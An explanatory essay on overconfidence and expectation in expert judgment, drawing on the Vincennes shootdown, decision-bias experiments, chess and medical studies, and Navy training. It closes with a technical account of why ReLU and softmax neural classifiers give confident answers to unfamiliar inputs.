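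The US Department of Defense's report allows a rough estimate of the prior odds that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was military. Ten civilian flights were due to leave on July 3, although some were legs of the same service. The Iranian air force had flown 25 two-plane patrols between June 2 and June 15, nearly four aircraft a day, and in the last week of June it added about one F-14 patrol a day. That is very roughly one military aircraft for every two civilian flights, or prior odds of 0.5 to 1. With those odds, even Crowe's cautious ratios of 2 and 2 give only about an 11% chance, on the correct data, that the aircraft was military.

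On these numbers, the choice of comparison group changes the odds more than the weight given to the climb and the code. Changing the group lowers the odds from 62.5 to 0.5, a factor of 125, while replacing the weak ratios with the strong ones lowers them by a factor of only 50.

Starting from all departures would leave out real reasons for concern, such as the gunfight, the aircraft's course toward the ship and its silence. These would have to be added as evidence, and they might raise the odds a great deal. Someone who starts from the challenge record has to avoid counting the same facts twice, because a ship may have challenged an aircraft for its course or behavior, in which case the 62.5 to 1 already partly reflects it.

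Base rates alone don't determine which group to use. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (2010) distinguished between being permitted and being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability. He also allowed for judgments with no single definite probability. This seems to describe the position of a captain who knew both that most challenged aircraft were military and that airliners left Bandar Abbas every day.

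Klein's figures are also limited because they count military aircraft, not attackers. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been on February 2, so there is no record that any of the 125 challenges involved an aircraft that went on to attack a ship. An aircraft that is probably military isn't necessarily likely to attack. A transponder code may help to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but a climb does little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter on its way to a patrol. A climb mainly suggests that the aircraft isn't diving at the ship. The table doesn't separate the question of whether an aircraft is military from the question of whether it is attacking, and the crew may not have separated them either after someone said "F-14".

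### Counting the prior twice

In each row of the table, the prior enters the calculation once. A crew that expects a military aircraft and then gives a climb its proper weight reasons soundly, even if it is wrong about this aircraft. The reasoning goes wrong when the expectation also changes how the crew reads the climb, because the crew's experience then counts twice, once as the prior and again as if it were new evidence.

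Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose a judge thinks one explanation is ten times as likely as another, a confidence of 91%. The judge then sees five pieces of evidence, none of which favors either explanation. If the judge takes each one as doubling the odds of the favored explanation, the odds rise from 10:1 to 320:1, and confidence reaches 99.7%. The judge feels that five separate observations have confirmed the original view, though none of them supported it.

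It can be hard to tell this error from reasonable doubt about an instrument. Marvin Cohen, who questioned the usual account of decision biases in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), thought it was often wise to explain away a mild discrepancy because the evidence might be unreliable. *Sources of Power* describes his idea of "snap-back", in which people patch their explanation of events until they have explained away too much, and then look for another.

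A judge can use the odds to tell when to stop patching. Suppose an altitude report is wrong one time in ten, attackers always dive and airliners always climb. A report of a climb is then nine times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. If the odds of an attack start at 62.5 to 1, one such report lowers them to 6.9 to 1. An attack is still more likely, so the judge should think there is an 87% chance that the report is wrong, but should still use the lower odds when the next report arrives. If that report also describes a climb, and its errors are independent of the first report's, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1 and an airliner becomes slightly more likely.

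A judge who discarded each report because it was probably wrong would still be at odds of 62.5 to 1 after ten reports. The judge can reasonably believe that a report is mistaken but should still count it as evidence. If two reports came from the same broken altimeter, the second would add almost nothing, so checking a different source is more useful than checking the same one again.

### Experiments on distorted evidence

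Testing whether people read evidence differently once they favor an answer requires knowing how they would have read it otherwise. J. Edward Russo and colleagues devised a method for this in the 1990s. In *The Distortion of Information during Decisions* (1996) and later work, people chose between two options, such as two restaurants, and learned about them one feature at a time. After each feature, they rated on a nine-point scale which option it favored and said which option was ahead. A control group rated the same features in a way that kept them from forming an overall favorite.

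People's ratings moved toward whichever option was ahead, typically by about half a point to a point. Russo and colleagues called this *predecisional distortion*, because it happens before anyone has made a choice to defend. As a result, the features people see early matter a good deal. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy established what each person valued, then presented the information that favored the worse option first, which made people more likely to choose it. What counts as a good restaurant is partly a matter of taste, so these experiments are a milder test than reading a number off a screen.

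Olga Kostopoulou, Russo and others applied the method to doctors in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (2012). About 100 family doctors worked through three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. The opening information favored one diagnosis, and the doctors then rated further symptoms and findings that were meant to be neutral between the two. A separate group of doctors rated the same findings without the rest of the case, as a baseline. The first group tended to read the neutral findings as supporting the diagnosis they already favored.

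The follow-up, *Predecisional Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014), used a separate rating scale for each diagnosis. On average, doctors mostly underrated a finding's support for the rival diagnosis and did little to overrate its support for the leading one. If something similar happened on the Vincennes, the crew may have discounted the signs of an airliner without finding any new signs of a fighter. That would fit the muted response to the officer who suggested commercial air, but it would not explain someone mistaking a climb for a dive.

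Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon studied a broader effect in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). Students first gave their opinions on several general questions, such as whether an electronic bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. They then judged a libel case that raised the same questions, in which a company sued an investor over a message posted on a bulletin board. The students disagreed on the verdict, but many were highly confident in their choice. Their opinions on the separate questions had also shifted to agree with the verdict they chose, a change known as a *coherence shift*.

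In one experiment, Holyoak and Simon varied what students learned about the investor's motives. This also changed their opinions on points that the motives had no bearing on, such as whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper. The experiment is perhaps the closest laboratory parallel to the Vincennes, where a belief based largely on a transponder code may have affected how people thought the aircraft's altitude was changing. However, the students were weighing arguments without time pressure, not reporting measurements.

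None of these participants were in a position like that of a ship's crew. Perrin, Barnett and colleagues came closer in *Information Order and Outcome Framing* (2001), which tested experienced US Navy tactical officers on a simulated combat task. The officers' judgments of an unidentified aircraft depended partly on the order in which the evidence arrived. In the odds formula order makes no difference, since multiplying the same numbers in a different sequence gives the same result. (Order can matter legitimately if it carries information of its own, as when an aircraft that has been flying normally suddenly turns toward the ship.)

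The officers gave extra weight to the most recent evidence, which you would not expect if the first label had simply distorted how they read everything after it. This pattern fits a captain who heard of a rapid dive in the last half minute better than it fits a crew that clung to a code from several minutes earlier. Experience evidently didn't stop the officers from treating evidence inconsistently, but it didn't make them stick to their first impression either.

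Together, the experiments are good evidence that people, including trained professionals, count their expectations twice. The measured distortions are mostly modest changes in how much ambiguous evidence seems to mean. Scenario fulfillment, as Fogarty described it, is the much stronger claim that a person may report the opposite of what a display shows, and the evidence for it is still largely the Vincennes incident itself.

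### Judging a decision by its outcome

People looking back at a disaster also have expectations, because they know how it ended. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard test for it in 1975, which Woods and Cook describe in *Perspectives on Human Error*. Everyone reads about the same event, and some people are also told how it supposedly ended, with different endings given to different people. Researchers then ask everyone to estimate how likely each ending was, ignoring any ending they were told.

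One of Fischhoff's events was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. Woods and Cook note that warning people about this effect does not remove it, and that people also misremember what they thought beforehand.

*Outcome bias* is the related tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, which Woods and Cook also cite, anesthesiologists reviewed descriptions of care that had harmed a patient. The descriptions came in pairs with identical care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the experimenters changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage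 points.

Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, the air-defense officer on the British destroyer Gloucester, saw a radar contact coming off the coast of Kuwait and believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. American A-6 jets had flown over the same area the day before, many with their identification equipment off, and they looked the same as a Silkworm on radar. Riley had been expecting an attack because Allied troops were about to overrun the launch site, and he had warned his crew minutes earlier. He shot the contact down, and the crew waited four hours to learn that it was a missile and not an American plane.

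Riley told Klein that the contact had seemed to be accelerating, but the recording showed no acceleration. Rob Ellis, a British defense researcher, suggested that because a Silkworm flew lower than an A-6, clutter from the land would have hidden it for longer, and it would first have appeared farther out to sea than the jets usually did. Riley may have noticed this difference and experienced it as speed. If so, he misdescribed what he saw, but his sense that something was unusual came from the evidence and not just from his expectation.

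If the contact had been an A-6, investigators would have found that Riley expected a missile, decided within seconds that he was looking at one, and reported movement that his instruments had not recorded. They could have called his error scenario fulfillment. But although Riley was convinced from the start, he waited about 44 seconds for a second radar to measure the altitude, and gave the order only when it showed 1,000 feet, where a missile would be. He deserves credit for this check, which the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes did not make, whatever the object turned out to be.

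*Hindsight bias* quotes Fischhoff's 1982 warning that hindsight puts our theories to "inordinately weak tests". His warning helps explain why the theory that Klein distrusted is appealing. Once we know a crew was wrong, its expectations look like an obvious cause, and we don't count the times similar expectations led other crews to the right answer. A fairer test would need judgments and confidence recorded before anyone knew the outcome, including judgments that turned out to be correct.

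It is still reasonable to learn from an accident. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, argue that whether a conclusion is learning or bias depends on when someone draws it. The Navy could use what it had learned about Flight 655 to redesign its displays and drills, but it could not reasonably assume that Rogers had known, with the aircraft 12 miles away, what analysts in Virginia worked out from the tapes several days later.

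## How sure experts are outside their experience, and what training changes

Michael Riley, on the Gloucester, decided within seconds that a radar contact was a missile, and he was right. The crew of the Vincennes were just as sure that their contact was a fighter, but it was an airliner. Klein thinks that experienced people make most of their decisions under pressure by recognizing a situation in this way, and his account includes a step that ought to catch mistakes.

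### How experts recognize a situation

Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about difficult fires. They expected the commanders to compare perhaps two options before acting, but the commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared any. The interviews led to the *recognition-primed decision* model, which Klein (1993) sets out in *Naturalistic Decision Making*. It has roughly four steps:

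1. The expert matches the situation to a familiar type. This brings to mind sensible goals, the cues that matter, what should happen next, and the usual response.
2. If the stakes are high, the expert imagines carrying out that response to see whether it would work.
3. The expert acts on the first option that seems workable, adjusting it or moving on to another if it has a flaw.
4. If events don't match the expectations from step 1, the expert looks for more information and reconsiders what type of situation this is.

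The fourth step is a human form of anomaly detection. For example, a commander who thinks a fire is an ordinary kitchen fire expects water to suppress it. If the fire keeps returning, it may have started somewhere else.

In one of Klein's cases, two Iranian F-4 fighters circled near a warship and turned on the radars that pilots use to aim missiles. The ship's commander tried to imagine how a pilot would carry out such an attack, but he could not make a plausible story fit what the jets were doing, and harassment fitted better. He held his fire and sent radio warnings, and no attack came. He had also told his crew to watch for signs that he was wrong, such as a sudden turn away, which tends to follow a missile launch.

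This check depends on having the right expectations, which takes experience. Klein describes a review of about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses. They admitted to 25 wrong choices, 21 of them due to lack of experience. One fairly new fire commander judged a fire controllable because he had not noticed that the building used balloon construction, in which a small fire can weaken the whole structure. He had no reason to expect trouble until the roof became unstable.

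People can also notice something unexpected and explain it with the diagnosis they already have. On a simulated flight, an engineer responded to low oil pressure by reducing an engine's power. This cut the flow of fuel, which helps to cool the engine, so the temperature rose. He had learned about this effect in training but forgotten it, so he took the heat as another sign that the engine was failing and shut it down.

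The 25 errors include only those people recognized and were willing to admit, so they don't give a true error rate. Someone who unknowingly misread the evidence would not have reported the mistake. The review therefore only weakly supports Klein's view that faulty reasoning matters little compared with inexperience.

Accident records show more of the errors that people failed to catch in time. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) examines 37 accidents to which US investigators thought the crew had contributed. Poor tactical decisions played a part in 25 of them, and crews had often continued with a plan, such as a landing, despite signs that they should change it. Orasanu and Martin suggest that these signs were often ambiguous or built up gradually, and that earlier successes in similar conditions had made the risk seem smaller. But a list of accidents leaves out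 the crews who continued in the same conditions and landed safely, so it can't show how often continuing was too risky.

The model also predicts that the first option an experienced person thinks of will usually be good. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, tested this with 92 chess players, most of them strong amateurs. Each player chose a move quickly in four positions, then listed other candidates and picked the best. An earlier study of stronger players had found that their first moves were better than their later ones. Among the lower-rated players here, the first move had no clear advantage, although quick choices were no worse than considered ones. The test used only four positions, but the result suggests that the prediction may hold only at a fairly high level of skill.

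### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired experts, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment. The two worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- **The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues.** A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse. Public information about a company gives little sign of where its share price will go, because the price already reflects it.
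- **The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues**, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who had a knack for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease.

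A novel situation can meet the first condition but not the second. Their example is a fire in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. The fire follows the same physics as any other, so there may well be signs of a coming collapse, but the firefighters have never had a chance to learn them.

Within one profession, people are skilled at some tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are cheap. People often can't tell where their skill ends, and neither can those who rely on them.

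The expert's confidence is not one of the two conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how well the available information hangs together, not how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat the same thing can therefore make someone very sure, as when much of the Vincennes's crew heard the same F-14 label. A hunch based on real skill also feels the same as one based on a crude shortcut.

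This seems to conflict with Klein's view that experts notice when a situation is strange, but according to the article, two different abilities are involved. Experts can be good at noticing when events break a pattern, such as when a fire behaves oddly, but even they are poor at examining their own minds to tell whether a hunch comes from skill.

The distinction is plausible, but experts can fail to notice that a case is outside their experience. Kahneman and Klein quote the saying that true experts know when they don't know, and add that nonexperts do not. Outside their experience, experts are partly nonexperts, and if nothing about the case looks strange, they have no more warning than anyone else. The two conditions help people decide which kinds of judgment to trust, but applying them to a single case requires someone to notice that the case is new.

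### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Experiments can test whether experts notice that a problem needs a different method. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. He then gave them a puzzle that looked similar but needed a simpler method. They failed to solve it 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a group who had not practiced the first method. In this *Einstellung effect*, named after a German word for a mental set, a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one.

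Luchins's participants were hardly experts after a few puzzles, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested strong chess players in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008). The players looked for the shortest win in a position that contained two, a famous five-move sequence called the smothered mate and a less familiar mate in three moves. Everyone saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter.

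The experimenters also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to predict how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter win | Predicted to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| 6 international masters | 5 | 50% | 86% |
| 11 masters | 4 | 18% | 74% |
| 11 candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 59% |

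The players who had failed then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of them found the three-move win. They had the knowledge to solve the problem, but the familiar solution had kept them from using it. The familiar solution lowered their success rate to about that of players three standard deviations weaker who saw only the altered position. With a gap that large, the weaker player would almost never win a game.

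The experts' predictions were too high by 36 to 59 percentage points. The experts were judging other players, not their own answers, so this error is not quite the gap as this reference defines it. But it shows that experts can badly underestimate how easily a familiar pattern misleads people like themselves.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a later experiment that tracked the eyes of candidate masters working on the same problem. The players said and believed they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate, so they mostly weren't considering alternatives. If this is common, an expert's sincere claim to have looked for other explanations is weak evidence that they did.

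Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the finding with other positions and found a limit to it. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. When the familiar move was a blunder, none of the experts chose it. This fits Klein's model well. A player can spot a blunder by imagining what happens next, but a good move passes that test, so the player has no reason to keep looking.

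The limit may not be absolute. In one of the positions in the 2008 study, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of candidate masters found the best move. But more skill helped in that study, so it would be wrong to conclude that expertise makes people rigid. In a second set of four problems, an average of 92% of the international masters and grandmasters found the best move, compared with 35% of the candidate masters.

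### Looking straight at an anomaly

Experts may also miss an anomaly because their attention is elsewhere. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. In the last scan, the experimenters inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

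Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. None of the untrained people who did the same search noticed the gorilla either, so expertise didn't cause the failure. But expertise can make people more likely to miss something unexpected. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), people compared two fingerprints, one of which had a gorilla hidden in it. When the gorilla covered nearly the whole print, formed by thickened ridges, 2 of 20 professional analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices. The two groups did not differ significantly when the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print.

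The analysts did much better on the matching task, judging 93% of the prints correctly compared with the novices' 69%. Ridge thickness varies with finger pressure, so analysts learn to disregard it, and the large gorilla was made of variations in ridge thickness. The result is somewhat fragile, because the difference in noticing the gorilla was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned it without prompting.

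Both experiments show that experts' sense that nothing is unusual is poor evidence that nothing is. Neither shows experts making a confident misjudgment. Nobody had asked the radiologists about gorillas, and missing one didn't make their answers about nodules wrong. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 articles and concluded that most of the studies don't clearly separate inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing things.

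The same review describes more practical examples. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Experience may have helped because a gun is relevant to an officer's job, whereas a gorilla isn't relevant to a radiologist's. In another study, neuroradiologists missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients during routine readings of brain scans. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

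### How little confidence falls on hard cases

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder cases to diagnose. They diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and about 6% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

Later studies have mostly found milder versions of this pattern:

- In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns' accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, a drop of more than a third. Their confidence ratings fell by about a seventh.
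- *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) used seven cases. On the case that people most often got right, accuracy was 70% and average confidence 7.2 out of 10. On the case they most often got wrong, accuracy was 35% and confidence 6.3.
- In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023), median confidence was 8 out of 10 for correct diagnoses and also for incorrect ones.

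A rating of 7 out of 10 may not mean "I have a 70% chance of being right", so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is uncertain. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025) allows a rough estimate for physiotherapists, who rated their confidence out of 100. On the medium and difficult cases, their confidence averaged 62 and 63, but no diagnosis got more than 44% and 42% of their choices, respectively. If each case had one correct diagnosis, at most 44% and 42% of the choices were right, so the average ratings, read as percentages, were at least 18 and 21 points too high.

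Doubt is useful if it leads people to seek help, but it may not. The young hospital doctors in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) wanted to consult other resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some experts are better at judging when they are likely to be right. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a study of facial melanoma, doctors were more accurate when they were more confident, whatever their experience. High-confidence diagnoses were right 76% to 80% of the time in all four experience groups. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this, since doctors who examine skin lesions see many similar cases and often get a laboratory result afterwards.

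These cases were hard, but not necessarily novel. A case can be hard because the signs are ambiguous or because a common disease looks unusual. People who design hard cases may also favor ones where the obvious answer is wrong, and a doctor who is well calibrated in ordinary practice would look overconfident on those. This is a fair objection to calling doctors overconfident in general, but it matters less for novel situations, where the obvious answer is often wrong too. The studies make it likely that doctors' confidence would fall too little in novel situations, although they don't measure by how much.

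### Petrov's false alarm

Expectation can also keep people from believing a false warning. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command center that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

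Petrov later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve many missiles, and that starting a nuclear war with five made no sense. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He said afterwards that he had not been certain.

His expectation helped him avoid an error that could have been catastrophic. This one case refutes the idea that experts would always judge better without expectations, but it doesn't show how often expectations help. As with Riley, the same reasoning would have looked like bias if the outcome had been the opposite. We also can't tell how much his idea of what an attack would look like mattered compared with his distrust of the satellites or the lack of confirmation from radar.

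Petrov and the commander who faced the F-4s each had a specific idea of how an attack would unfold, so events could contradict it. This may matter more than whether they turned out to be right. The Navy had warned the crew of the Vincennes that an attacker might behave normally until the last moment, so normal behavior could not count as evidence against an attack.

### What training changes

After the Vincennes shooting, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It worked on displays, individual and team training, and preparing people for stress. The work on displays addressed a known weakness of the Vincennes's consoles, which had shown altitude only as a number. Klein's 1993 report includes a design for the same class of ship with separate screens for trends in altitude and in distance.

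In a trial of a prototype TADMUS display, Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins (1996) found that eight experienced Navy teams needed less discussion to clarify the situation, identified more of the important contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These improvements are worthwhile, but the Vincennes had taken defensive action against something that wasn't a threat. A display can prevent that mistake by making a climb obvious. On the Gettysburg, however, the identification data were faulty, and displaying them more clearly might have made the crew even surer.

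As part of the same effort, Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman taught officers to build a story that explains all the evidence, test it for gaps and conflicts, examine the assumptions needed to rescue it, and plan for the possibility that it is wrong. In one exercise, the instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the officer's assessment to be false, and the officer has to explain how that could be. In tests on simulated naval scenarios, trained officers noticed more evidence against their own assessment and thought of more alternatives. Novel situations call for this kind of thinking, but the scenarios involved recognizable ships and aircraft whose intentions were unclear, and an officer in a test knows that there is probably something to find.

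*Considering the opposite* works in a similar way. In an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), people with strong views on the death penalty read studies about it. Some were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction. Their evaluations were less one-sided, whereas telling people to be fair and unbiased did little. The technique therefore seems a good remedy for the kind of distorted reading of evidence described in the previous section. It helps less when the right answer is something the person has never heard of, because asking "what if this isn't St. Louis encephalitis?" doesn't bring West Nile virus to mind.

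In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain, and because doubters feel freer to speak. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or other methods did. They did not measure whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem also requires a planning meeting, so a crew with three minutes to decide can't use one.

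Lowering confidence on every case can make it less accurate overall. The judge from the first section is 90% sure of every answer and gets 91% of familiar cases and 10% of novel ones right. Training that cut the judge's confidence to 70% on every case would reduce overconfidence on novel cases from 80 points to 60. It would also make the judge underconfident by 21 points on familiar cases, which are 99% of the total. To do better, training has to lower confidence on novel cases in particular.

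The 2023 study of interns tested something close to this by giving some interns feedback on their performance, others information about the correct diagnosis, and the rest neither. It measured how much of the variation in accuracy was associated with confidence, where 0% means that confidence is no guide to accuracy.

| Feedback | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% |
| On performance | 11% | 2% |
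| Information | 22% | 1% |

Feedback made the interns' confidence a better guide to their accuracy on easy cases, though still not a good one, and made no real difference on difficult cases. Longer training might do more, since interns are beginners. But the result is discouraging, because a warning would be most useful on difficult cases.

Training helps most clearly by making more situations familiar. The fire commander who misjudged the balloon construction checked for it at every later fire. Klein also cites the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who argued that operators build expertise by testing the limits of a system, and that the worst failures can happen when they haven't been allowed to. Exercises with failed sensors or airliners near a battle would give crews that experience safely. These exercises would help with the next faulty sensor, but not necessarily with a problem the instructors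 hadn't thought of.

Hults and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about noticing the unexpected. Training may help by making some things less unexpected, but it might not help people notice what they truly don't expect, and standard tests of attention don't predict who will notice. The researchers suggest having someone with different expectations or a different task review the case. Someone also has to listen to that reviewer, and the two crew members on the Sides who recognized Flight 655 may not have been listened to.

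## Why neural networks give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A standard image classifier has no "none of these" option, whereas a doctor can say that they don't recognize a disease. The classifier's softmax step divides all the probability among the classes it was trained on, so it always gives one of them as its answer. How confident that answer is depends on how the network computes its scores and on what training rewarded.

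### From a picture to a probability

A picture enters a classifier as a list of numbers, typically the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. These numbers pass through layers of computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then sums the results and a constant called a *bias*. The last layer produces one score, or *logit*, for each category. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size.

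The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k* and the sum runs over all the classes. With two classes, the winner's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is its lead over the loser.

The softmax function computes probabilities only from the differences between a network's raw scores, called logits. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 9 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", while a photograph of an airplane gets −5 and −9. The airplane's low logits might have been a sign that it resembles neither animal, but "cat" leads by 4 in both cases, so the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 98% for both photographs.

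A classifier's top probability can't fall below an equal share among its categories, which is 50% with two categories and 0.1% with a thousand. A classifier with many categories can therefore give an unfamiliar input a lower top probability than one with few.

Training widens the gap between the correct label's score and the others. The usual training penalty, *cross-entropy loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is 0.69 at 50%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so a network can keep reducing its penalty by raising the probability of answers it already gets right. The penalty is calculated only on the training examples, so it doesn't directly limit confidence on other inputs.

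### Moving far from the training data

Many networks use *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its total if the total is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula for the logits.

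Multiplying every number in an input by a larger and larger factor moves the input outward along a straight line. The input will cross some boundaries between regions, but it can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing logit's lead over the others increases without limit.

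Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 at some point in this last region. If we ignore the biases, which stay fixed, the lead grows in proportion to the input:

| Input multiplied by | Lead | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The larger inputs contain no new evidence of a cat. They are just further from anything in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input *x* is multiplied by a growing factor α, the probability a ReLU network gives to one class tends to 1. The exceptions are the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. A ReLU network applies a linear formula in each region of input space, and the theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region's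 formula. This condition is mild, and the result covers networks with convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't prevent the overconfidence, because the network reaches the same probability once the input moves further out.

The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but a pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they then forced the values back into the range allowed for pixels, the standard networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images, so the limit on brightness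 offers little protection against this kind of input.

Some classifiers do become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In a *radial basis function* network, the scores depend on the input's distance to stored examples and approach zero when it is far from all of them. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network then gives every class a nearly equal probability.

A value in a medical record may have no firm maximum, and a typing error can make it enormous while the others stay normal. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines what happens as a single feature grows. If this feature and all the others still affect every logit in the last region, the network's probabilities stop changing. So do four common measures of uncertainty: the top probability, the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread), and two measures of disagreement among several networks. These measures then no longer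 show that the input is becoming more unusual.

This conclusion is weaker than the one about confidence, because a steady uncertainty reading can still be high if several networks settle on different answers. In a small test, Ulmer and Cinà found that networks trained to differ from one another left fewer areas of fixed certainty. They left open whether the result holds for categorical features or for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many newer networks use.

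### Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones

Most unfamiliar inputs don't contain extreme numbers. Hein and colleagues also tested their digit classifier on several ordinary kinds of pictures that were not in its training data.

| Pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% |
| Handwritten letters | 82% |
| Items of clothing | 65% |
| Gray photographs of animals and vehicles | 49% |
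| Random noise | 46% |

Apart from digits, confidence was highest for letters, which look most like digits. Some letters are hard to tell from a digit, such as O and 0, but most aren't. None of the ten available labels was correct for a letter. With every letter counted as an error, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 82 points.

The order in the table isn't a general rule. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 83% confident on noise, compared with 74% to 80% on four sets of unfamiliar photographs. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum with ten classes. But the effect didn't carry over to unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. On photographs from a related set with 100 other categories, its confidence stayed at 76%.

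These photographs are harder because they share features with the known classes. A network learns whatever features separate its training categories, and these may not be the features that define them. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network can use grass to identify cows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this *shortcut learning* and argue that it is the common cause of many failures that researchers had treated separately. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change.

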